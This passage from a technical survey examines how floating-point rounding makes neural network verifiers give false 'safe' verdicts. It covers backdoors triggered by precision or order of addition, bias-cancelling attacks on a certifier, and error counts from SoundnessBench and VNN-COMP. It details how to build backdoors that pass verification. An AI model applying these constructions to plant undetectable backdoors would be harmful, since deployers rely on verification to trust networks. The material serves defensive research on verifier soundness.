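Zombori and colleagues designed their network to exploit absorption, and they attribute the false verdicts to a rounding error in all three solvers (Gurobi 9.0.2, CPLEX 12.10 and GLPK 4.64). They report no tolerance settings and did not vary the tolerances to rule them out as the cause.

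The test with noise on the weights is indirect evidence that absorption, rather than solver tolerance, hid the bias. Noise of one part in a billion leaves the large weights almost unchanged, yet MIPVerify with Gurobi then found the switch every time it still worked. If a solver scales the constraint for neuron C so that its largest coefficient is about 1, the bias of 1 becomes about 6 × 10^−17, and the typical noisy input to C, about 18 million, becomes about 10^−9. Both are far below the tolerance of 10^−6, so if the tolerance hid the bias, it should have hidden the noisy value too. Absorption would remove only the bias, which is consistent with the result.

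Splitting the large weight over many layers does not make the problem easier for a solver. Gurobi warns modellers against the same trick. Replacing a coefficient of 10^6 with six successive factors of 10 makes the model look better scaled, but a violation of 10^−6 at one end of the chain still grows to 1 at the other.

Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify relies on ordinary rounding errors at borderline images, not on absorption on that scale. Tolerances probably affect where MIPVerify's verdict changes, since the search locates that point in steps of 10^−7, a tenth of Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance. If the true smallest margin is between 0 and 10^−6, Gurobi may report either a counterexample or infeasibility, and either answer is valid under its tolerance. Jia and Rinard do not report the solver's settings, so their results do not separate the effect of tolerance from that of rounding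 inside the verifier.

Their attack on CROWN involves no solver tolerance because CROWN calculates its bounds without a solver. Jin and colleagues' attack on a Gurobi encoding leaves the same uncertainty as the attack on MIPVerify.

### Tighter tolerances and safety margins

Tightening the tolerances reduces false counterexamples. With an integrality tolerance of 10^−9, the switched-off ReLU could output at most 10^−5 instead of 0.1. Tighter tolerances are much less effective against false "safe" verdicts, and can even cause them. According to *GUROBI General Feasibility*, part of the manual for AIMMS, a modelling system that uses Gurobi, a feasibility or integrality tolerance that is too low may make the solver wrongly report that a problem is infeasible.

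Binary64 numbers near 10^10 are about 2 × 10^−6 apart, so a single rounding can make a constraint on numbers of that size miss its target by more than a tolerance of 10^−6. The solver may then reject a correct solution. With a tolerance of 10^−9, the same thing can happen with numbers near 10^7. Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* describes changing the tolerances as generally unhelpful for numerical problems and recommends reformulating the model. Gurobi also has a setting that makes the solver calculate more carefully, partly by using higher precision, but this does not bound the remaining error.

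Another remedy is to verify a network at a larger radius than one intends to claim. Jia and Rinard consider verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. For an ordinary network, this probably helps. In the two-input example, reducing the radius by 0.00001 increases the smallest margin by 0.00005, which is hundreds of times a typical binary32 rounding error in such a small network. Someone checking a trusted network could reasonably take this precaution.

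Jia and Rinard argue that claiming a slightly smaller robust radius than the one verified guarantees nothing, because no floating-point complete verifier has a proven limit on its error. The true radius could be much smaller than the claimed one. They also mention that other researchers saw MIPVerify return "not a number" for networks with some weights removed, and a small reduction in the radius would not fix that failure.

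The backdoor in the digit classifier supports their reply. It switches on when one pixel rises by just over 0.05, so a claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.09999 would be as false as a claim for 0.1. Reducing the claim to 0.05 would exclude this backdoor's trigger, but the attacker could choose a lower threshold.

Requiring the correct class to win by a minimum margin has the same weakness, because an attacker can scale up the scores and their rounding errors together, as in the attack on CROWN. A margin gives a guarantee only if it exceeds a proven bound on the errors of both the verifier and the running network. Jia and Rinard consider it extremely challenging to obtain a bound that is both sound and tight.

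## Proofs about real numbers that fail for the network as it runs

A verifier with no rounding errors and no tolerances can still approve a network that misbehaves in use, because its "safe" verdicts are true of the network in real arithmetic, but the running network rounds. Two studies have produced such failures. Szász and colleagues, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, presented networks that detect the precision or the order of addition of the system running them and change their answers accordingly. Murray attacked a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness.

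### One sum in two orders

The standard protection against rounding errors is interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value always stays between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the value the running network computes can still fall outside these limits.

Their counterexample is the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in binary64. The two 1s are interchangeable, so the only question is whether they are added to each other first. Slides by Szász (2025) give the results:

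| Order | Running network | Exact value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 only |

In the first order, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. The same happens when the network adds the second 1, so both are lost. Interval arithmetic accounts for this uncertainty in its limits. After one addition, they are 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. Adding 1 to each gives 2^53 + 1 and 2^53 + 3, which round outwards to 2^53 and 2^53 + 4.

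In the second order, 1 + 1 is 2, and binary64 can represent 2^53 + 2 exactly. Nothing needs rounding, so a verifier that uses this order gets 2^53 + 2 for both limits of its interval. That is the correct sum in real arithmetic, but a network that uses the first order gets 2^53, which is outside the interval.

Adding one more neuron turns this into a false verdict. Let s be the sum, and let the next neuron compute ReLU(2^53 + 2 − s). The verifier proves that this neuron's output is always 0, but the output is 2 when the network runs. If a wrong class wins whenever that output exceeds 1, the verifier returns "safe" even though the network gives the wrong class every time.

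Interval arithmetic works if the verifier uses the network's order of operations and precision. Rounding to nearest always gives either the rounded-down or the rounded-up value, so each partial sum of the running network stays between the verifier's limits. With the same order, a verifier may also use less precision than the network, because its limits are then wider. With more precision, the limits can exclude the network's result. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, binary64 intervals give exactly 1, but a binary32 network gets 0. Binary32 intervals give 0 to 2, which covers both answers.

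Szász and colleagues extend the proof to variants of interval arithmetic. Some of these track symbolic expressions to get tighter bounds, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a neuron adds ωp, q and −ωp, where ω is very large, and p and q are outputs of earlier neurons. A symbolic method cancels the two large terms and reports the range of q, which is the tightest possible range in real arithmetic. A network that adds ωp and q first may lose q to rounding and output 0, even if q is never 0.

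### Neurons that detect precision and order

A detector neuron adds numbers whose exact sum the attacker knows but whose computed sum depends on the environment. To detect precision, it can compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, as above. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a signal that is 0 in exact arithmetic and in binary64, but 1 in binary32. An attacker can use this signal to control a switch like the one in the 2021 backdoor, without a trigger in the image.

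The same three kinds of term can reveal the order of addition. In binary32 with ω = 2^25, for example, adding 1 to ω or −ω leaves it unchanged. Each row of the table is a neuron that stores its terms in a different sequence, and each column is a different choice of which two terms to add first.

| Stored terms | First two | Last two | Outer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω, −ω, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, ω, −ω | 0 | 1 | 0 |
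| ω, 1, −ω | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exact sum is 1 in all nine cases, but the computed sum is 1 only if the large terms cancel before either of them absorbs the 1.

An attacker can combine these neurons to detect a single order of addition. For example, subtracting the outputs of the second and third neurons from 1 and applying a ReLU gives 1 when the system adds the first two terms first. The result is 0 for either of the other orders, and also in exact arithmetic, where it is ReLU(1 − 1 − 1). A verifier can therefore prove that the backdoor never switches on, and the proof is correct for the real-number network.

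The order of addition can serve as a trigger because it differs between ordinary processors. A processor that adds one number at a time works from left to right, while one that keeps several running totals combines numbers that are not adjacent. A GPU may divide a long sum among many threads. Szász and colleagues' detectors exploit such differences, for example between a CPU and a GPU.

### Ten verifier set-ups

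Szász and colleagues tested five backdoored networks. Accuracy was 98.11% in environments that left the backdoor off, the same as that of WK17a, the digit classifier that carried the 2021 backdoor. It fell to 0.11%, or 11 of 10,000 test images, in environments that switched the backdoor on. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 1,000 right, so the backdoor replaces correct answers with wrong ones rather than scrambling them. The 2021 backdoor did the same with its one-digit shift.

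All ten verifier set-ups tested on these networks missed the backdoor that responds to precision. Among the backdoors that respond to the order of addition, all ten missed Order3 but caught Order1.

The precision result is the clearest failure of practical soundness, since the trigger needs only a switch between binary32 and binary64, both standard formats. α,β-CROWN had passed the re-test of the 2021 attack but failed against this one.

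Catching Order1 does not show that a verifier accounts for different orders of addition. A verifier that computes in floating point adds numbers in a particular order, and if that order happens to trigger the detector, the verifier finds the backdoor without checking any other order. The same tools fail on Order3, which suggests that they do not account for order in general.

None of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered Order3, so the "safe" verdicts were true of the network as it ran in all of them. The verdicts would be false only on a system that added the terms in the order Order3 detects. Such a system is possible, and the file that describes the network does not rule it out, so a "safe" verdict meant to cover every implementation is wrong. But Order3 is much weaker evidence of danger in current deployments than the precision backdoor.

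Szász and colleagues conclude that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. That may be too broad, since Murray lists several verifiers designed to cover rounding in the running network, including DeepPoly and two tools that translate the network into C code for general-purpose program verifiers. The ten set-ups do show that passing an attack based on one rounding error is little evidence that a tool will withstand an attack based on another.

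### The cost of covering every order

If an environment can vary the order of operations, a practically sound verifier has to cover every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes practical soundness significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

The number of possible orders of addition grows rapidly with the number of terms. Ignoring swaps of the two numbers within a single addition, three terms can be added in 3 ways, ten terms in 34,459,425 ways, and a hundred terms in more than 10^184 ways. Many neurons add hundreds of terms, and each neuron in a layer could in principle use a different order. To compute the exact set of possible outputs, a complete verifier would have to find the worst combination of orders as well as the worst input.

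An incomplete verifier has a cheaper option. Murray uses a standard bound on the rounding error when a neuron multiplies n inputs by their weights and adds the products. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero, the error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 in binary32 and 2^−53 in binary64. The bound holds for every order of addition, and calculating it takes about as much work as evaluating the neuron once.

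For the precision detector above, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 2^25, so the bound is about 6. The verifier can prove only that the result lies between −5 and 7. That range includes the 0 that a binary32 network computes, so the verifier would not wrongly rule it out. But the range also includes many values that no order can produce, and later layers may widen it further. Covering every order is feasible if the verifier may answer "unknown" more often. The difficulty that Szász and colleagues describe applies mainly to verifiers that guarantee a definite answer.

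The bound also assumes that each operation follows the usual rounding rules, but some software does not. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces binary32 results smaller than 2^−126 with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray had to derive larger error terms for such systems and ran the experiments on different software.

### A certifier that never rounds

Murray had published the exact-fraction certifier in 2025 with James Tobler and Hira Taqdees Syeda. Its limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change is called a Lipschitz constant, L. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most L × d. The certifier accepts an image at radius ε if

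margin > L × ε

for every rival class. Distance here is Euclidean. One L covers all possible inputs, which usually makes it an over-estimate near any particular image.

Before these experiments, that over-estimate might have seemed a sufficient safeguard, since it makes the certifier reject many images that are in fact robust.

The required margin is a weaker safeguard at smaller radii. At ε = 0.3 and L = 1, an image needs a margin above 0.3, which is millions of times a typical binary32 rounding error. At ε = 10^−7, it needs a margin just over 10^−7, while binary32 numbers slightly above 1 are 1.2 × 10^−7 apart. This is why Murray's searches on ordinarily trained binary32 models found false certificates only at radii near 10^−8 to 10^−6. Nobody needs a guarantee at such a radius, so the certificates for these models are sound in practice.

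A larger L would not remove the problem, because in floating point two inputs can be as close together as the format allows and still give outputs that differ by a fixed step. No constant multiplied by the distance can cover that step at every distance.

### Large biases that cancel

Murray made the steps bigger to produce false certificates at normal radii. In the MNIST model, Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer's biases to subtract the effect of that constant. In real arithmetic these changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on the biases, so the certifier uses the same L as before.

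In binary32, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant rounds the neuron's original output to a multiple of 0.0625. A neuron that would have output 0.30 now outputs 1,000,000.3125, and 0.3125 remains after the output layer subtracts the constant. An original value of 0.34 also gives 0.3125, but 0.35 gives 0.375. The output layer also multiplies these large numbers by its weights and adds the products, which causes further rounding errors of similar relative size. Murray estimates that the attack increases the gap between the running network and the real-number network by about six orders of magnitude.

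The change reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the accepted images, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network puts in a different class. The same attack was more effective on the other two models, both of which lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

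| Dataset | Added bias | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 4,000,000 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

Murray found these images with projected gradient descent, taking 200 steps from each of five starting points. After every step, the search rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file and ran the binary32 network on the result. Murray then checked each pair's distance and the certifier's test in exact arithmetic. The search could easily have missed other counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

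Unlike Jia and Rinard's images, both images in each pair could be saved as ordinary files without being altered. Murray's result also needs no unusual environment, and holds for one fully specified way of running the network, in which the computer rounds every operation to the nearest binary32 number.

Some of the refuted certificates may be unjustified even for the real-number network, because the certifier's exact calculation starts from the scores that the binary32 network gives the original image. In the altered models, those scores already contain large rounding errors. If rounding inflates the margin between scores, the certifier could certify an image whose true margin is too small. The certifier's proof of correctness still holds, because it covers the calculation and not the scores fed into it.

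The attack gives the attacker less control than a backdoor does. It makes the network erratic near certain images, and the attacker has to search for the ones on which it fails. A backdoor with a switch changes the answer in a way the attacker chose in advance.

### Weights that anyone could spot

Biases of a million and canceling pairs of weights of 2^24 or more stand out in a trained classifier, and Szász and colleagues concede that their backdoors are "quite obvious to detect". But they set out to show that the verifiers are not practically sound, and a false verdict on any network, however odd, shows this.

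A reviewer would probably reject a supplier's network with such weights. Even if the attacker had spread the weight over many layers, as Zombori and colleagues did, a crude check on the largest number the network computes as it runs would flag it.

Lower precision makes the required weights less conspicuous. In half precision, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A weight of 256 is still large for a trained network, but far smaller than 10^17. Many accelerators add 16-bit products in binary32, which would preserve the 1 within a single neuron. An attacker might avoid this by splitting the sum across two layers, so that the hardware has to store the intermediate result in 16 bits.

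The weight-noise test also becomes less reliable. With the recommended noise of one part in a billion, a weight of 2^24 changes by at most 0.017, which is too little to affect a detector that depends on a difference of 1. Noise of one part in a million would typically shift the sum by about 10, which would usually leave the backdoor either off in every environment or on in every environment, and an accuracy test would expose it if it were on.

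Murray answers the objection by noting that the ordinary and altered models have the same Lipschitz constants and nearly the same margins, so a certifier based on real arithmetic cannot distinguish them. The ordinary certificates are trustworthy because the rounding errors are small, but the certifier never checks this. A reviewer who looks for large weights is checking it informally. This seems a fair description of the gap, and it suggests closing it with a bound on the rounding error. Murray's own certifier includes such a bound and rejects all of these counterexamples.

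### Environments that differ every day

The evidence suggests that real systems do vary in the ways these attacks require, contrary to the other half of the objection. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* illustrates the everyday variation with a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the entries should add up to 1, but Nvidia's A100 GPU gives about 0.99999994 and its successor, the H100, gives about 0.99999905, because they group the terms of the sum differently.

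The order can change even on a single machine. GPU threads may add their results in whatever order they finish, and *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that this alone can cause an unaltered input near a class boundary to be misclassified. It also describes an attacker who reliably causes misclassifications by running other work on the same GPU to influence the order, without controlling the network or its input. According to the same paper, standard robustness results that ignore such effects may be too high by up to 4.6%.

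Language models vary in the same way. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these small numerical differences to identify the hardware and software that produced a model's output.

Such differences are harmless when the top class scores well above the others, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues compared networks before and after compilation, which turns a network into fast code for a particular processor. They tested three widely used compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs always differed, by up to about one part in a million, but the predicted class was the same for all 100 randomly chosen test inputs.

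They then looked for inputs on which compilation does change the class, and found patterns that trigger such a change in 31 of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The search starts from inputs whose two highest scores are almost equal, so these cases closely resemble Jia and Rinard's borderline images, and an ordinary user would seldom encounter one.

An attacker who designs the network can do much more with the same small differences. If a backdoor depends on the environment alone, running the test images on the deployed system would reveal it, because accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%. But the attacker can also require a pattern in the image, and Chen and colleagues built networks with backdoors of this kind. Before compilation, the pattern had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation by standard, unmodified software, the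 pattern triggered the backdoor every time, while answers on clean images stayed the same.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* avoids the accuracy drop in another way, by changing the network's output only for an image chosen in advance. The attack first trains the network until that image lies almost on a class boundary, then makes small changes to the weights until two GPUs classify it differently. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs tested, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The method becomes ineffective when the attacker targets more than about four images at once, and one further training step on clean data removes most of the backdoors. The results show that hardware can serve as a trigger, but nobody ran a verifier on these networks.

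A company that controls its own systems can remove much of the variation. Szász concludes in his slides that people need to verify a network together with the environment it will run in. If the hardware, software and order of addition are fixed and known, ordinary interval arithmetic in the same order is enough to cover the rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues note that PyTorch lets users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks in the ONNX format, does not.

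They also point to networks that use whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the total stays within the format's range, so a detector for the order of addition cannot work. Verifying such networks requires different tools, because mainstream verifiers represent a network's values as real numbers.

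## Wrong verdicts in benchmarks and competitions, without an attacker

In every case described so far, someone set out to find weights or inputs for which rounding makes a verdict false. Verifiers also return wrong "safe" verdicts on ordinary test problems. These errors are hard to notice because nobody knows whether the hardest problems in the usual benchmarks have counterexamples.

In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the verifier Marabou returned "safe" for every problem in a set of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No competitor found a counterexample, but the verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *SoundnessBench*, which presents test problems with known answers.

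### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues train small networks on random points with random labels. Around each point they take a region of radius 0.2 or 0.5. In half of the regions they plant a counterexample near a corner by moving every coordinate by at least 98% of the radius. They then train each network to misclassify the planted counterexamples while resisting attacks everywhere else. The resistance matters because many verifiers start with a quick attack search and, if it succeeds, report the counterexample without running the proof methods under test.

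Training a network to misclassify a planted counterexample conflicts with training it to hide that counterexample from attacks, and a plain version of the training fails. Zhou and colleagues make the wrong class lead by only 0.01 at the counterexample, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. They also train on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together, because with only the newest attacks, the network kept losing its resistance to older ones and no counterexample stayed hidden.

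The benchmark has 26 networks with ten planted counterexamples each. Zhou and colleagues kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attack programs could not find. They added 260 problems without a planted counterexample so developers cannot assume the answer is always "unsafe".

They gave the problems to four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can divide a hard problem either by the state of individual neurons or by ranges of the inputs, and the test covered both.

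| Verifier | Wrong "safe" verdicts, out of 206 | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | vision transformer (19), tanh (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
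| PyRAT | 0 | |

All the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small square of an image with its mean, and the library computed bounds as if each square started where the previous one ended. For networks with a different spacing, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's errors remain unexplained, although its developers suspect that the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems caused them.

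The zeros in the table are weak evidence of soundness. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved none of the average-pooling problems, even those without a planted counterexample, so they had little chance to give a wrong verdict there. Neither tool supports the vision transformers.

The benchmark is also insensitive to small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the input region and the bounds on neurons. On the four networks they tried, no wrong verdict appeared until they had shrunk these by between 26% and 50%. In another test, the verifiers could discard more than a third of the new subproblems at each step before a wrong verdict appeared. Zhou and colleagues present these results as a sign that the benchmark works, and it does catch gross bugs. But ordinary binary32 rounding in a network this small changes a bound by roughly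 a millionth, so a verifier with errors of that size would pass.

### What a wrong answer costs in the competition

VNN-COMP covers a wider range of networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. The organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a counterexample. The organisers run that counterexample through ONNX Runtime to check whether it violates the property.

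In 2025 the competition's organizers found that the same input could be a counterexample on one machine and not on another, because the machines round differently. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepts a counterexample even if it falls short of violating the property by up to 10^−6.

Both the tolerant and the strict check can be unfair near the boundary. Suppose a property fails when class B scores at least as much as class A. If B is always at least 5 × 10^−7 behind, "safe" is correct, but an input where B is exactly that far behind passes the tolerant check as a counterexample. If B instead leads by 10^−8 on some input, the property is false, but rounding in the organisers' run may erase the lead, so the strict check rejects a true counterexample.

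| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10^−6 | Correct answers, no tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,439 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 1,101 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2,092 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 2,575 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 1,596 |

The published error counts combine wrong "safe" verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. The other totals show that all 433 errors that appear only with the tolerance were "safe" verdicts. With the tolerance, each tool keeps the same number of accepted counterexamples, and its number of accepted "safe" verdicts falls by exactly its number of new errors.

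Most of the wrong verdicts came from SobolBox, which samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and answers "safe" if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. It is not a verifier in the usual sense, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. NNV's 19 errors were all on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They probably came from NNV's method for large networks, which has only probabilistic guarantees.

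The six tools other than SobolBox had 7 errors and 11,673 correct answers with no tolerance, and 58 errors and 11,622 correct answers with the tolerance. These counts include only errors that another tool's counterexample or the organisers' check exposed.

### Properties that were both proven and violated

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, with one network and 50 problems. According to its description, every problem has a counterexample, and a "safe" answer probably indicates a bug. Yet the results with no tolerance credit NeuralSAT with 12 correct "safe" verdicts, CORA with 18, and α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to all 50 problems, so some properties counted as both proven and violated.

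The same thing happened on CIFAR100. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations and NNV for 190 proofs. There were only 200 problems, so at least 19 must have counted as both violated and proved.

Kaulen and colleagues attribute the difference between their two scorings to rounding on different hardware and do not discuss SoundnessBench separately. Judging by the totals, the contradiction apparently arose because a counterexample that violated the property only within the tolerance earned points for the tool that found it, but did not count against a tool that had answered "safe". When the tolerance was applied in both cases, the 30 "safe" verdicts became errors, and the scores on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500 points for NeuralSAT and from 180 to −2,700 for CORA.

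If the benchmark's description is right, all 30 verdicts were wrong at any tolerance. Running the planted counterexamples could have confirmed this, but only counterexamples submitted by the tools counted under the rules. The cause of the wrong verdicts is unknown, but it cannot be the bug in auto_LiRPA, because this network has no pooling layers.

The two PyRAT verdicts counted as errors may well have been correct for the exact properties. PyRAT ran on a CPU, where its developers claim that it allows for rounding, and the counterexamples against it were accepted only because of the tolerance.

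Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, under the earlier tolerance, two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The new rule requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers run each input on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts in full. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^−4, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a tool that answered "safe".

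This protects correct verdicts from penalties based on borderline inputs. It also lets a wrong "safe" verdict go unpenalized when only borderline inputs contradict it, which is another reason to treat the error count as a minimum. Ladner and colleagues also point out that the check covers only one implementation, which itself rounds.

SoundnessBench grew to 60 problems on two networks in 2026, and its description no longer says that every problem has a counterexample. The organisers had proposed in 2025 to judge the tools against known answers, and in 2026 they were still planning to do so.

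Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Eight of them had errors on the regular benchmarks:

| Tool | Counted as wrong | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These counts again mix the two types of error, so they do not give the number of wrong "safe" verdicts. For example, most of Agate's 955 errors are probably bad counterexamples, not false claims of safety. A late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples made them invalid, and the organisers accepted none of them. Vibecheck was one of five tools with no errors and came second overall with 3,108 correct answers. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

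### SAT-ReLU with the attack search switched off

Nobody has traced any of the wrong "safe" verdicts above to rounding inside a verifier. The best candidate for such a case comes from the same competition's SAT-ReLU benchmark, where the correct answers are known in advance. Each of its 100 networks encodes a Boolean formula. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the networks that encode them have counterexamples.

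The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, but a counterexample must use only 0s and 1s. The network enforces this with a second output, which is positive whenever some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must make that output 0 or less. One way to build such a penalty for an input x is ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0.5 at x = 0.5.

In this design, the second output is exactly 0 at a counterexample, because it is continuous and positive at every nearby input. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on that output from 0 to even 10^−8, the verifier excludes the counterexample.

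In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 problems correctly, and PyRAT made no errors in 59 answers. Tsao and Talbot point out that α,β-CROWN's competition settings for this benchmark combined a MILP solver with attack search. For their nine-problem test, they switched off attack search in every tool that had it and left most other settings at their defaults. α,β-CROWN then relied on its branch-and-bound method, which splits a problem into parts and computes bounds for each.

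Each problem had a limit of five minutes. The wrong verdicts were all on the three smallest, of which the first and third have counterexamples:

| Verifier | Small 1 (unsafe) | Small 2 (safe) | Small 3 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | **"safe"** | unknown | **"safe"** |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | **"safe"** | unknown | unknown |
| PyRAT, CPU | timeout | "safe" | timeout |
| PyRAT, GPU | **"safe"** | "safe" | **"safe"** |
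| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | counterexample | "safe" | counterexample |
| Marabou, CPU | counterexample | timeout | counterexample |
| JET, CPU and GPU | counterexample | timeout | counterexample |

JET is Tsao and Talbot's own solver, which bounds its rounding errors. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on the six larger problems, so it gave only three definite answers in the test, all wrong. The sample is tiny, but the verdicts were clearly false, because the formulas can be satisfied and the real-number networks therefore have counterexamples. In the competition, four tools had supplied accepted counterexamples for all 50 such networks, so the verdicts were also false for the networks as they run.

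Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic. This is plausible because the benchmark has no slack and PyRAT went wrong only on the GPU, where it does not control rounding. But PyRAT's CPU version timed out on both problems, so it did not get them right either. A simple programming error could have the same effect. A program that takes a lower bound of exactly 0 as proof that an output cannot be "0 or less" would return "safe" here even without rounding. Comparing the computed bounds with exact ones would distinguish the two explanations, but Tsao and Talbot do not report doing so.

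The test also shows how attack search can hide faulty proof code. In normal use, the search often finds a counterexample before the faulty code returns a verdict. This helps users only when counterexamples are easy to find.

### What agreement between tools establishes

The competition finds most errors when two tools disagree about a property that is not borderline, since at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement on "safe" is much weaker evidence than a valid counterexample, which outweighs any number of "safe" verdicts.

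Sometimes no tool finds a counterexample that could expose a wrong "safe" verdict. In the 2025 vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT returned a total of 275 "safe" verdicts, and no tool found a counterexample to any problem. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the problems for which an attack succeeded. They warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

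Tools can also agree on a wrong verdict because they share code. On one average-pooling network in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both declared all nine unsafe problems safe when splitting on neurons, because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which SuperSimple also uses. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and others call the Gurobi solver, so an error in Gurobi could affect several tools.

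Independently written tools may still miss the same problem. For example, all ten verifier set-ups missed the backdoor that responds to precision. Agreement is more convincing between tools that differ in both method and arithmetic, such as a MILP-based verifier and one that bounds its own rounding errors.

The competition already requires tools to supply an input with every "unsafe" answer. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose also requiring a proof with every "safe" answer.

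## Proofs of safety that a separate program checks

A proof of safety is useful only if checking it is much easier than finding it. A verifier is a large program built for speed, and proving such a program correct is close to infeasible. A proof checker only confirms that each recorded step follows from the constraints, without repeating the verifier's search. A much smaller program can do this, and users then need to trust only the checker. Developers of logic-based solvers already use this approach.

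A proof checker rejects an invalid step whatever caused it, including rounding, a solver tolerance or a programming mistake such as the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to prove its "safe" verdicts, because they knew of no neural network verifier that could do so. The floating-point attacks were part of their reason. Their introduction cites Jia and Rinard twice, once as evidence that verifiers contain errors like any other program, and once for the danger that rounding makes them unsound. It also cites a study of bugs in other verification software and the report on the 2021 verification competition.

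### Adding constraints up to a contradiction

A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers that combines linear constraints into a plain contradiction. Suppose a solver claims that y ≥ 2, y ≤ x and x ≤ 1 cannot all hold. Each constraint can be written as an expression that must be at least zero:

- y − 2 ≥ 0
- x − y ≥ 0
- 1 − x ≥ 0

Multiplying each by 1 and adding the results cancels x and y and leaves −1 ≥ 0, which is false. The certificate is the list of multipliers, 1, 1, 1. In general, the multipliers can differ. An inequality's multiplier must not be negative, because that would reverse the inequality, but an equation can have any multiplier.

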